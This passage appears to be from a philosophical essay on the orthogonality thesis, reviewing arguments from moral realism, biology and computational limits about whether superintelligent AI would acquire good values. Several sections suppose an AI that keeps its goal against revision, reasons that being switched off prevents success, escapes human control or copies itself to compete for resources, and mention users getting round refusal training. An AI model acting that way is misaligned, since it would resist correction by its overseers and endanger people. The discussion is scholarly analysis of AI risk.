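If studying morality improved people's conduct, one might expect ethics professors to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, tested this with a survey of professors in five American states. They contacted 980 people in early 2009 and received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Respondents rated kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour. For some questions, such as those about voting, the researchers also had direct evidence of behaviour.

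The table shows some of the results, along with those of a separate experiment in which the researchers sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. The figures are from their 2014 overview of this research, *The Behavior of Ethicists*.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
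| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to the student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists were far more likely than professors outside philosophy to think that eating meat was bad, but the difference in what they had eaten was not statistically significant. On a secondary measure, though, 27 per cent of ethicists said they ate no meat from mammals in a typical week, against 20 and 14 per cent in the other groups. Ethicists also reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust offered half the sample a $10 donation to charity for returning the survey, the ethicists' response rate was 59 per cent with or without the offer, while the other philosophers' rate rose from 59 to 67 per cent.

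The overview combines 17 measures of conduct, including missing library books and slammed doors at conferences. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists behaved badly, by the researchers' classification, 30.1 per cent of the time, and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Pooling all the observations gives 20.8 and 21.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them.

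An earlier manuscript of the survey study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), sets out several views that such data might support. On the "booster" view, moral reflection uncovers moral truths and improves behaviour. On another, it uncovers moral truths but doesn't change behaviour, as someone who doubts that moral knowledge motivates people much would expect. Reflection might also just help people justify what they were going to do anyway, or it might affect neither attitudes nor conduct. The results count against the booster view but don't settle which of the others is right, partly because nobody can check whether ethicists know more moral truths than other people.

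This study may tell us little about AI. Many of its measures relied on self-reports, and more than half the philosophers gave at least one answer that looked suspicious. Ethicists might also have started out worse than average and improved to average. Voting and answering emails are very different from deciding whether to exterminate a species. Most importantly, nearly everyone in the sample already had ordinary human sympathies and knew a good deal about right and wrong, so the study compares different amounts of reflection among people who mostly share the same motives. It is some evidence that studying ethics does little to improve a professor's conduct, but it cannot show how moral knowledge would affect a vastly more intelligent mind that began with no sympathies.

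### Irrational goals and bad planning

Realists often appeal to Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Parfit specifies that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be just as bad, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that the day of the week is a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. If his preference is irrational, then someone can be irrational without being ignorant or making a logical mistake.

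The realist concludes that some goals are irrational in themselves, so a fully rational being would not have them. Bostrom can agree, since the man might still plan perfectly well. Calling him irrational criticises what he wants, but gives no reason to think he will fail to get it or would lose a war against someone with more sensible preferences.

He might not plan so well after all. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, discusses a version of the case by the philosopher Sharon Street, who calls the agent Hortense. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she must find a way to stop herself. She could hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will remember the plan and try to escape them. Petersen thinks Hortense seems more like someone whose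 final goals change twice a week than like one person with an odd preference.

Hortense's trouble, however, comes from the change in what she wants, not from its strangeness. A machine that counted only paperclips made on days other than Tuesday would have a very odd goal, but it would have the same goal every day. It could do its repairs on Tuesdays and never need to outwit itself. Street also describes a creature that could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without conflict, because it remains calm about pain when Tuesday arrives. So Hortense's case shows that some irrational preferences make planning harder, but a steady desire for paperclips does not.

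### Whether a general reasoner would notice

Realists have a better argument that doesn't depend on Hortense. Nobody would expect a superintelligent machine to be a creationist, even though some intelligent people are, and we can imagine a mind that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution. Whatever makes the machine good at reasoning in general would work on biology too. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is therefore weak evidence about what to expect. A machine clever enough to conquer the world would presumably have studied moral philosophy, if only to manipulate people. It would be strange if it could follow every argument in the subject and never notice that paperclips are not worth a single life.

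The realist can add that people have already done something similar. Evolution shaped human minds to leave descendants, but people have used them to question their own instincts and to find truths that had nothing to do with survival, including mathematical truths about things nobody can see or touch. If a general reasoner can discover that there are infinitely many primes, it is not obvious why it could not also discover moral truths.

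The comparison with evolution gives only limited support to the claim that an intelligent agent would discover moral truths, because a creationist machine would make mistakes that it had reason to correct. It would struggle to explain fossils and fail to predict that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics. If it needed human workers to make paperclips, those mistakes could reduce its output. A machine that never formed a moral belief of its own would make equally good predictions about wire, markets and even people, as long as it knew what people believed about morality. Mathematics is a closer comparison, since nobody observes numbers either. But false arithmetic spoils plans and false mathematical claims lead to contradictions, while the goal of making paperclips doesn't seem to do either.

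Changing a goal takes more than discovering a truth. The creationist gives up a false belief when the evidence is strong enough. The paperclip maximiser need not believe anything false, such as that paperclips are good or that they matter more than people. It only has to choose the actions that lead to the most paperclips. Learning that paperclips are worthless would then be like learning any other fact that has no effect on the number of paperclips.

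The realist's best answer is that a real AI might not be like this. Its makers may be unable to write a goal directly into it. It may instead learn its goals along with everything else, and come to pursue things because it judges them worth pursuing, as people often seem to do. A mind like that could discover that it was wrong to think paperclips were worth pursuing. This is a reasonable argument against treating the likelihood version as obvious, but it depends on how people build AI, and it doesn't count against the possibility version.

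Some weak historical evidence supports the realist. In a short introduction to his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But these scientists and intellectuals had human upbringings and loyalties, and some had friends whom the Nazis persecuted, so it is hard to tell how much their intelligence affected whether they supported the Nazis.

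### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think a superintelligence would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence includes everything human minds can do. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an agent with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too.

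Müller and Cannon question the reply that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. Superhuman programs for chess and Go already exist, and they are harmless because they never consider anything beyond the board. To be a threat, such a program would have to start thinking about bribing its opponent or protecting its electricity supply, which Müller and Cannon describe as moving from a narrow frame to a wider one. They list thoughts that the argument seems to allow a superintelligent Go player, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and others that it seems to exclude, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no principled reason why the player should have the first kind of thought but not the second.

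Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The example is meant to show that general intelligence is more than problem-solving, but everything the general does in it, including rethinking the problem, serves the goal of winning. A general might also ask whether the war is just. Müller and Cannon's argument needs that kind of reflection, but their example gives no reason to think that skill at winning wars leads to it.

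Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could consider changing its final goal. But it needs a standard for choosing between making paperclips and preserving ecosystems, and while it is deciding, its standard is still how many paperclips will result. By that standard, it will nearly always do better to keep its goal. He allows for exceptions. The machine would change its goal for the sake of paperclips if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it made conservation its goal, and offered it a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return.

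Häggström responds to the list of thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that a person can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe that one. He then argues that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false for the Go-playing machine, because negative utility for it means winning fewer games.

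This last argument is too quick, because it gives the claim a meaning the realist doesn't intend. Häggström sees the problem and tries other meanings. If the claim is that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine could easily see that this is true and still not care. But he accepts that most of his reasoning fails if there are objective moral truths that any intelligent agent would discover and act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it but gives it some probability.

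The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never really been its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

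Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't deny that, although they read it as denying any relation between intelligence and this ability. They need to show that reflection would give the machine a reason that it would act on, and their main support for this is that people sometimes revise their goals. They say that the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation would need its own defence, and Dung's amoralist is one such defence.

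Another response is to define intelligence differently. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that AI researchers commonly treat intelligence as a means to whatever goals an agent has. One could instead define it to include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. An agent with this ability could question the goals people gave it, and might refuse them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the choice between these definitions as a question of values, since it affects what kind of machine people try to build.

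Under the wider definition of intelligence, a paperclip maximiser would be less intelligent than it seemed, though no worse at making paperclips. The definition may still be useful if it gives developers a reason to test how well a machine judges goals as well as how well it plans.

### Petersen's argument from coherent goals

Petersen tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without assuming that moral truths motivate by themselves. He starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal. A programmer who wanted a machine to make paperclips would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips in a computer simulation, and paperclips that could never hold paper because the machine had used it all up. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

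It is hard to see how anything can learn a final goal. If a machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its final goal already. If it had no standard, the change was arbitrary and it learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He replies that people seem to learn final goals by making vague ones more specific, so that they fit better with each other and with what they believe. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we think he has found a better goal and not just a different one. The standard he meets is coherence, which Petersen thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

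Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that coherence alone doesn't make an agent good, since a perfectly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering. His argument therefore also relies on facts about machines. A machine's plans depend on cooperation from its future selves, as the trouble with Hortense's plans shows. Software can also copy and divide itself, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goals. Petersen concludes that a machine should care about the goals of the whole chain it belongs to.

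Petersen argues that this chain also runs back to the people who designed the machine. The machine would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Its designers are connected to other people in similar ways, so the machine would find no clear place to stop, even if its designer was a madwoman bent on revenge. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is at least close to ethical reasoning.

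The step backwards, from successors to designers, is the weakest, and Petersen says it is his own addition to ideas Bostrom already accepts. A machine that wants paperclips has an obvious reason to care what its successors want, because they will make the paperclips, but no similar reason to care what its designers wanted. The designers' intentions are good evidence about the goal they meant to give it, but that evidence is useful only to a machine that is trying to find out what they meant. If it already wants to find that out, its designers solved much of the problem when they gave it that goal.

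Blurred boundaries between selves don't help as much as Petersen hopes either. They are a problem for egoists, who care about themselves in particular and so need to know where their selves end. A paperclip maximiser is not an egoist, and could treat itself, its copies and its makers alike as equipment. It could also settle its questions about staples and simulations coherently in many ways, such as by aiming for useful paperclips or for as many paperclip-shaped objects as possible.

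Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough for someone to specify in advance. If a programmer could describe a prototype paperclip exactly, including its alloy and range of sizes, a superintelligence that set out to make as many as possible would put humanity in serious trouble. He is inclined to doubt that a genuine mind could have such a simple goal, but he doesn't rely on this. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

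## Whether values must grow out of needs and social life

Another objection to the orthogonality thesis starts from biology. Much of what people care about seems to grow out of having bodies that can starve or bleed and spending years depending on others. Nobody reasons their way into minding pain or missing a friend. If every mind has to acquire its values in a similar way, engineers cannot simply choose a goal for an intelligent machine.

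Some people who make this objection claim only that values come from needs. Others add that social life also produced high intelligence, so an intelligent mind without social values would be an anomaly.

### From needs to values

An animal that ate every berry it found would eventually eat a poisonous one. Natural selection weeds out such animals over many generations, but an individual animal needs some way to tell in advance which berries are poisonous, such as a bitter taste. It spits out the berry because it tastes bad, without knowing anything about poison or how many offspring it will have. Hunger, pain and loneliness work in much the same way. Each stands in for something that affected whether the animal's ancestors survived and reproduced.

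Learning attaches these feelings to particular things. A baby whose father feeds and comforts her comes to want him as well as milk and warmth. As she grows up, she starts to care about the people he cares about, the songs they sing together and the rules of their games. Eventually she may care about some of these for their own sake. She may still sing the songs decades after his death, when they bring her neither food nor company.

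By then, singing them is a final goal. That goal can be traced back to milk, but she doesn't sing to get milk, let alone to spread her genes.

### The need to belong

Psychologists have studied one such need, the need for other people, in detail. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, proposed that people have a drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. On their account, a person needs frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few people, and needs to believe that those people care about them and will continue to. Friendly strangers are not enough, and neither is a loving relative one never sees. Once a person has enough relationships, the wish for more should fade. Baumeister and Leary call this a need because they expect people without such relationships to suffer in their health or behaviour, not just feel sad for a while.

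They think evolution produced it. People in groups could share food, hunt large animals and watch for predators, and a child who hated being left alone was more likely to survive. Anyone who lived alone would tend to lose food to groups that wanted it. Selection would therefore have favoured people who found company pleasant and isolation distressing. These feelings guide learning, because people repeat whatever brought them company and avoid whatever left them alone.

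If people have such a need, they should form bonds easily, even when they have little to gain. Baumeister and Leary cite the Robbers Cave study, in which researchers randomly divided boys who had never met into groups. The boys quickly became loyal to their own group. When the researchers later combined two groups that had become bitter rivals and gave them shared aims, the boys mostly adapted, although the old hostility got in the way. The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues looked for a way of dividing people so trivial that nobody would favour their own side. They planned to add features one at a time until favouritism appeared, but it appeared immediately. Another team got the same result when it assigned people to groups by lottery.

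People also dislike ending relationships. Members of training groups with a fixed end date promise each other reunions, but few take place. Most people will even send a Christmas card to a stranger who has sent them one. Baumeister and Leary admit that this evidence is weaker, because researchers cannot break up couples as an experiment. Divorced couples may also stay in touch for practical reasons, such as looking after their children.

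In *A direct test of the belongingness hypothesis*, Malone, Pillow and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that people can have enough relationships. They asked three samples of students (872, 581 and 284 people) to list everyone very close to them and answer questions about each one. A relationship counted as "whole" if it met seven criteria, such as contact at least once a week, mutual concern, and an expectation that it would last at least another 10 to 20 years. Students with more whole relationships reported a stronger sense of belonging and greater well-being. In two of the three samples, each extra relationship made less difference than the one before. Students with more relationships that failed at least one criterion reported a weaker sense of belonging.

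This fits the idea of a need that people can satisfy. But the results are correlations between students' self-reports, so they cannot show that the relationships caused the well-being. The researchers also chose the cut-off points for "whole" partly by checking which ones best predicted belonging in a pilot group of 81 people.

Experiments on isolation are better evidence of a cause. For *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020), Tomova, Wang and colleagues had 40 people spend ten hours alone and, separately, ten hours without food. After isolation, they felt lonely and craved company. Parts of their midbrains responded selectively to social cues after isolation and to food cues after fasting, and these responses correlated with how much craving people reported. Other brain regions responded differently to the two cravings, so craving company is not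 simply a form of hunger.

The need for social contact may also be weaker than the need for food, at least over a few hours. A laboratory comparison in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* found that isolation made people lonelier but no hungrier, while going without food made them hungrier but no lonelier. The effects of food deprivation were almost twice as large.

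In mice, researchers can switch the motive on directly. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, kept female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their cagemates. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with the other mouse, though an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. The strength of this response varied widely among six genetic strains. Liu and colleagues identified one group of brain cells that was active during isolation and another during reunion. Using light to activate the isolation cells made mice that already had plenty of company seek more. The mice also avoided the chamber where the researchers activated these cells, which suggests that the signal is unpleasant, like loneliness.

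A signal that helped an animal's ancestors on average can still work against the animal. *Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance* describes the theory that loneliness evolved to make people reconnect with others, as hunger makes them look for food. But chronic loneliness may make other people seem less likely to offer protection or help. According to John Cacioppo's theory, which *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* calls the most established explanation of loneliness, lonely people tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour as unfriendly. They may then drive away the company they want.

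All this makes a good case that social needs shape human values, but it is much weaker evidence about which values will result. The boys at Robbers Cave became loyal to whichever group the researchers put them in. Baumeister and Leary imagine a young man with no family or close friends who satisfies his need to belong by devoting himself to a radical political movement. Someone else with the same need might volunteer at a hospice or join a gang. So even a mind with human needs could end up with a wide range of final goals, many of them nasty.

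### Heylighen on organisms and language models

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen extends the argument to all living things, and then to AI. He starts from the fact that an organism constantly rebuilds itself, turning food and oxygen into its own parts and getting rid of the waste. If this process, called autopoiesis, stops, the organism dies. Whatever helps the process is good for the organism and whatever threatens it is bad, and Heylighen thinks that all value begins with this distinction. Unlike a river that is drying up, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water.

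Heylighen borrows the term *vicarious selector* from Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of evolution. A vicarious selector is a mechanism inside an organism that rules out bad actions before natural selection can eliminate the organism. The bitter taste of the berry is one example. A cell's membrane is another, since it lets in nutrients and keeps out toxins. Selectors that evolved later tend to look further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain will avoid the bush. In people, the selectors include beliefs, concepts and social norms. They do not add up to a single score, and Heylighen considers the conflicts between them useful.

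Heylighen argues that a language model has nothing of this kind. It doesn't produce its own parts, and if the power fails, it stops without trying to restore the supply. Data centre staff maintain that supply, which plays no role in the model's decisions. Natural selection favoured organisms that could survive and reproduce, whereas developers selected the model for its usefulness to people. It therefore has *acquired preferences*, learned from human text and feedback, but no *inherent values*. Heylighen concludes that such a system will not want to dominate or exterminate people, because that desire comes from competition for scarce resources. He worries more that it will be servile and encourage users in their delusions.

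Learning to reason does not seem enough to give a machine an urge to dominate, but the machine might still want power for some other purpose, since power and survival help with almost any final goal. Heylighen answers that no system could work through all the possible steps towards such open-ended goals without values to determine which steps are relevant. If his argument fails, a machine's lack of a survival instinct is only modestly reassuring.

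The line between inherent values and acquired preferences is also blurry. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats responses that earn a reward, as a form of vicarious selection. A trainer can therefore do some of what hunger and pain do for an animal. Heylighen says that the preferences a model acquires this way lack the "persistence, flexibility and normative force" of biological values. Persistence, at least, does not seem to require a metabolism. He notes that developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, after training. A preference stored in those weights could stay the same for years, while an animal's hunger comes and goes several times a day.

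Heylighen does not think that giving machines needs would make them safe. If AI systems could copy themselves, and the copies that grew and spread best survived, they might evolve values of their own and then compete with people for electricity. In his view, today's systems are safer partly because they lack what gave people their values.

### Inserting goals and bringing up a machine

Heylighen credits language models with remarkable intelligence even though they have no needs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is less willing to separate intelligence from needs. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she objects to the idea that a machine could become superintelligent without any goals of its own and then have goals inserted by people. She finds "nothing in the current science of psychology or neuroscience" to suggest that intelligence could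 work this way. Human intelligence, she writes, is closely connected with people's goals, their sense of self and their social and cultural surroundings. She attributes many failed predictions about AI to the belief that researchers could isolate a pure intelligence. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would be much more likely to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing.

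Mitchell is right that people sometimes talk as if a goal could simply be added to a finished mind, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this. A machine's goals could develop alongside its abilities and still turn out very strange. Her conclusion that goals could not be "easily inserted" is about difficulty, so it counts against the no-extra-difficulty version of the thesis and perhaps the likelihood version, but not against the possibility version.

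The appeal to psychology and neuroscience is also weaker than it sounds. Nearly everything in those sciences concerns animals that evolved, so they probably offer little evidence about a mind that didn't, either for or against the thesis.

What a creature learns from its upbringing depends on the dispositions it starts with, so an AI that grew up among people might not acquire roughly human values, as some people hope it would. Warblers raise cuckoo chicks as their own, and the chicks still grow up to behave like cuckoos. Children learn from the people around them partly because they want comfort, company and approval. A machine would need something that made it respond to people in the same way. Its designers might provide this, but they might also provide something else or get it wrong.

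### Whether social life produced intelligence

A stronger objection is that intelligence itself came from social life. In the 1970s, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates became clever mainly to deal with one another. An animal in a group has to keep track of who is related to whom, who can be trusted and who is likely to retaliate. Each gain in intelligence makes that animal harder for the others to predict, so they benefit from becoming cleverer too. If high intelligence can arise only this way, any mind clever enough to outwit people should also have the motives of a social creature.

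There is some evidence for Humphrey's proposal. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. But the anthropologist Alex DeCasien and her colleagues later found that diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. This may be because finding ripe fruit takes more intelligence than finding leaves. Brain size is also only a rough guide to what an animal can do.

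Octopuses are hard to explain with the social theory. They can learn mazes and open jars to get food, yet most species live largely alone. A mother typically dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young cannot learn from her. Octopuses may have evolved their intelligence because they hunt many kinds of prey and must hide from predators without a shell to protect them.

So social life is probably not necessary for an animal to become a flexible problem-solver. It may still have been necessary for human intelligence, which relies on language and on knowledge that people have accumulated over thousands of years. No octopus has come close to that level of intelligence. Octopuses also get hungry and avoid injury, so they are no evidence that a mind could do without needs. But even if people could not have become so intelligent without society, a machine might not have to repeat the process.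 It can learn from what people have written, though how much of their outlook it picks up is a separate question.

People with strongly psychopathic traits feel little empathy or guilt, so if intelligence depended heavily on social feeling, they should do much worse than others on intelligence tests. But studies have generally found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and IQ. Highly psychopathic people are not typically brilliant, but their lack of conscience does not seriously handicap them on the tests.

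This is moderately good evidence that someone can reason well without caring much about other people. It doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser is possible, because psychopaths have human brains, grew up in human societies, and want things that other people want, such as money and status. Many are impulsive, and IQ tests do not measure how well someone carries out a plan over several years. Railton's suggestion that moral and intellectual abilities develop together could therefore be right about some abilities even if it is wrong about the ones that IQ tests measure.

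The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found a more direct link between intelligence and good behaviour. They grouped participants by higher or lower scores on an intelligence test and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. As they played more games, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring groups.

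When the experimenters made each game less likely to continue for another round, the difference between the groups disappeared. Cooperation in the more intelligent groups seems to have depended on whether it benefited them, rather than on intelligence making people nicer.

Whether cooperation benefits a selfish player can depend on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If the probability of another round after each one is δ, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − δ) points, and a player who always defects can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). When δ is 3/4, cooperating earns 12 points and defecting earns 8. When δ is 1/4, cooperating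 earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3. A completely selfish player who understood the game would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

A paperclip maximiser would do the same if points were worth paperclips. So the experiments support the view that intelligence helps people see when cooperation serves their goals, but they give little reason to think that intelligence changes those goals. A machine that no longer needed its partners would have as little reason to cooperate as a player in the last round.

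### How a value arose and what it takes to hold it

Bostrom accepts much of the biological argument. He grants that an intelligent alien from a social species might feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. He denies that an artificial mind must share any of these motives. Software copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, he allows, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. He therefore agrees with his critics that a mind's values depend on how it came to exist, but disagrees about how many ways a mind with goals can come to exist.

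Explaining how people got their values doesn't show what a mind needs in order to have values. The woman who still sings her father's songs once needed his comfort to come to love them, but she doesn't need it to love them now. If another person could be given her brain in its present state, that person would presumably love the songs too.

The mouse experiment illustrates part of this point. Isolation normally makes a mouse seek company, but Liu and colleagues produced the same behaviour without isolating the mice, so the usual cause was unnecessary in that case. This doesn't show that a machine could have such a motive, because the researchers only activated a circuit that evolution had already built into the mice's brains. Still, someone who thinks values require needs has to explain what a need contributes that no other mechanism could.

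One might answer that nothing would matter to a machine without needs. Heylighen thinks language models have no feelings because feelings require a body that events can help or harm. He may be right, in which case a machine might not care about paperclips the way people care about their children. But it could still choose the actions that lead to the most paperclips, and its lack of feeling would not protect people who were in its way.

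In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) give a biological account of human values but accept that intelligence in the abstract implies no particular goals. They suggest that human values combine the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural change. They think emotions such as attachment, playfulness, anger and love helped human cognition emerge. Their one qualification to the orthogonality thesis is that it is "not a free orthogonality", because an agent's goals affect which abilities it needs. For example, a system that picks out a family's best photographs needs computer vision but has little use for algebra.

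Sarma and Hay conclude from this that mammalian values might be a good starting assumption for an AI that tries to learn human values by watching people. Such an AI has to start with some assumptions, and better ones would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They imagine a household robot that notices how nutritious the family pet is, but not what the animal means to the family, and serves it for dinner. A robot that expected people to form attachments would be less likely to do this.

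The proposal is less clear about whether the robot would have these values itself or only believe that people have them. A robot that knew the family loved the cat would still need a reason to care. If engineers gave it mammalian motives, they would have to be selective, since Sarma and Hay's list also includes territoriality. Heylighen traces fights over wealth and power to the dominance hierarchies of social animals. Either way, Sarma and Hay treat human-like values as something builders would have to supply, as the thesis would lead one to expect.

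### Machines without needs

The objection from needs leads to a dilemma about machines that have none. Suppose first that such a machine can have goals. Then people can presumably give it odd or harmful ones. Heylighen says an AI's goals come from its users, and recognises that some users are terrorists and criminals. He wants developers to train models to refuse their requests, but admits that users may be able to get round this training. If a model's own values were enough to stop it serving a terrorist's goal, there would be less need for guardrails. Heylighen can reply that a model's learned values will usually keep it away from monstrous plans, but that is a claim about how people have trained it.

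If a machine without needs cannot have goals at all, then "goal" seems to mean something narrower than it does in the thesis. A chess program has no needs, yet it reliably steers the game towards checkmate, and it plays just as well whether or not we call checkmate its goal. Likewise, a more general planner could steer the world towards paperclips whether or not we called that its goal.

The critic can answer this objection only by arguing that a machine without needs could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. Mitchell's view suggests this, but Heylighen thinks existing models are already highly intelligent without having needs. The evidence from octopuses, psychopaths and economic games does not settle the matter, because every subject had a living body. A convincing argument would have to identify a mental task that engineers could not get a machine to perform without giving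 it needs.

Even a successful argument of that kind would not show that intelligent machines must have familiar values. An engineer could build a machine that needed electricity and spare parts, and it would probably come to value whatever helped it get them. It might become attached to the people who repaired it, or merely good at managing them. The biological account gives no reason to think it would still care about them once it could repair itself. Human affection seems to depend on a long childhood, a need for company and millions of years of selection against loners. The more it depends on that history, the less reason there is to expect it in a machine with a different history.

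## Whether a limited mind can keep its values separate from its knowledge

Besides his biological argument against the orthogonality thesis, Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real mind has enough computing power to keep its goal separate from its intelligence, as the three-part machine does. The machine running the factory had only two actions to compare. If it had 10 options at each of 20 steps, it would have 10²⁰ possible plans, and scoring them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. One more step would make that 30,000 years. A real agent has to ignore nearly all of its options, and something has to determine which ones.

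### Why exact maximisation is out of reach

A problem with a huge number of possible plans can still be easy. If each option adds a fixed number of paperclips whatever the machine does at the other steps, the machine can choose the best option at each step separately, and it has only 200 options to score. The problem gets harder when the value of one choice depends on the others.

The economist Modibo Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, worked out how much difference this makes. He studied choices among gambles with many parts, such as an investor's holdings in dozens of assets. He called a way of choosing tractable if the time a computer needs for it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Suppose the parts are interchangeable, as a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. Suppose also that P ≠ NP, a widely believed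 conjecture which implies that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method of solution. Camara proves that exactly maximising expected utility is then intractable unless the utility function is a plain sum over the parts:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

An investor who cares about her total income meets this condition only if she is indifferent to risk. When the parts are not interchangeable, the condition is looser and allows limited interaction. For example, whether a shopper needs sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where she lives, but she can work out what she would buy in each place and then choose the place.

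Camara shows that, for many goals, an agent that cannot maximise exactly can still use a fast method that guarantees a decent share of the best possible result, such as half or two-thirds. But the method's choices will not fit any continuous utility function, and a fast method whose choices do fit one cannot guarantee any share. So a limited agent may serve its goal better by choosing in ways that look irrational from outside.

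These results favour goals that are easier to compute, regardless of their moral worth. Maximising the expected total of paperclips from a machine's factories is about as easy as goals get, because the total is a plain sum, although the machine's choices interact again if the factories compete for the same steel. Human welfare is probably harder, because health, money and friendship affect one another. The no-extra-difficulty version of the thesis already allows for goals that are hard in themselves, so Camara's theorems don't refute it.

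Limited computing power may also prevent an agent from keeping its values separate from its beliefs. The standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, assumes that an agent can rank all its options and keep track of its beliefs and values separately. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that both assumptions are usually implausible. A shopper choosing among 10 goods has 1,024 possible baskets to rank, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods. Saying that people only behave as if they had done the calculation doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone whose choices always matched the solution to an intractable problem would have solved it.

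On the second assumption, Bossaerts and colleagues cite evidence that people fail to keep their beliefs and values separate when a decision involves more than five possible states of the world. This suggests that the three-part machine is a poor model of a person. We can infer less about computers from it, because a computer can store its probabilities in one file and its scores in another.

### The frame problem

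An agent that must ignore most things has to tell which ones matter without examining them all. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Heylighen illustrates its size with chess. With about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games to compare, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, the agent doesn't even have a list of possible moves.

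On Heylighen's account, living things cope because their values determine what they notice. An animal in a forest sees the snake and the fruit and hardly notices the bark, because its vicarious selectors have already discarded most of what it might have thought about, so it never builds a neutral picture of the forest to assess. A mind without values would have no way of deciding what to think about, so nobody could make it intelligent first and give it a goal afterwards.

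Heylighen thinks a machine with paperclips as its only value would be in much the same position. To protect its factories, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then how its precautions affect one another. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but bring rust, and replacing metal with concrete would bring concrete rot. Faster computers would hardly help, because every further step multiplies the possibilities.

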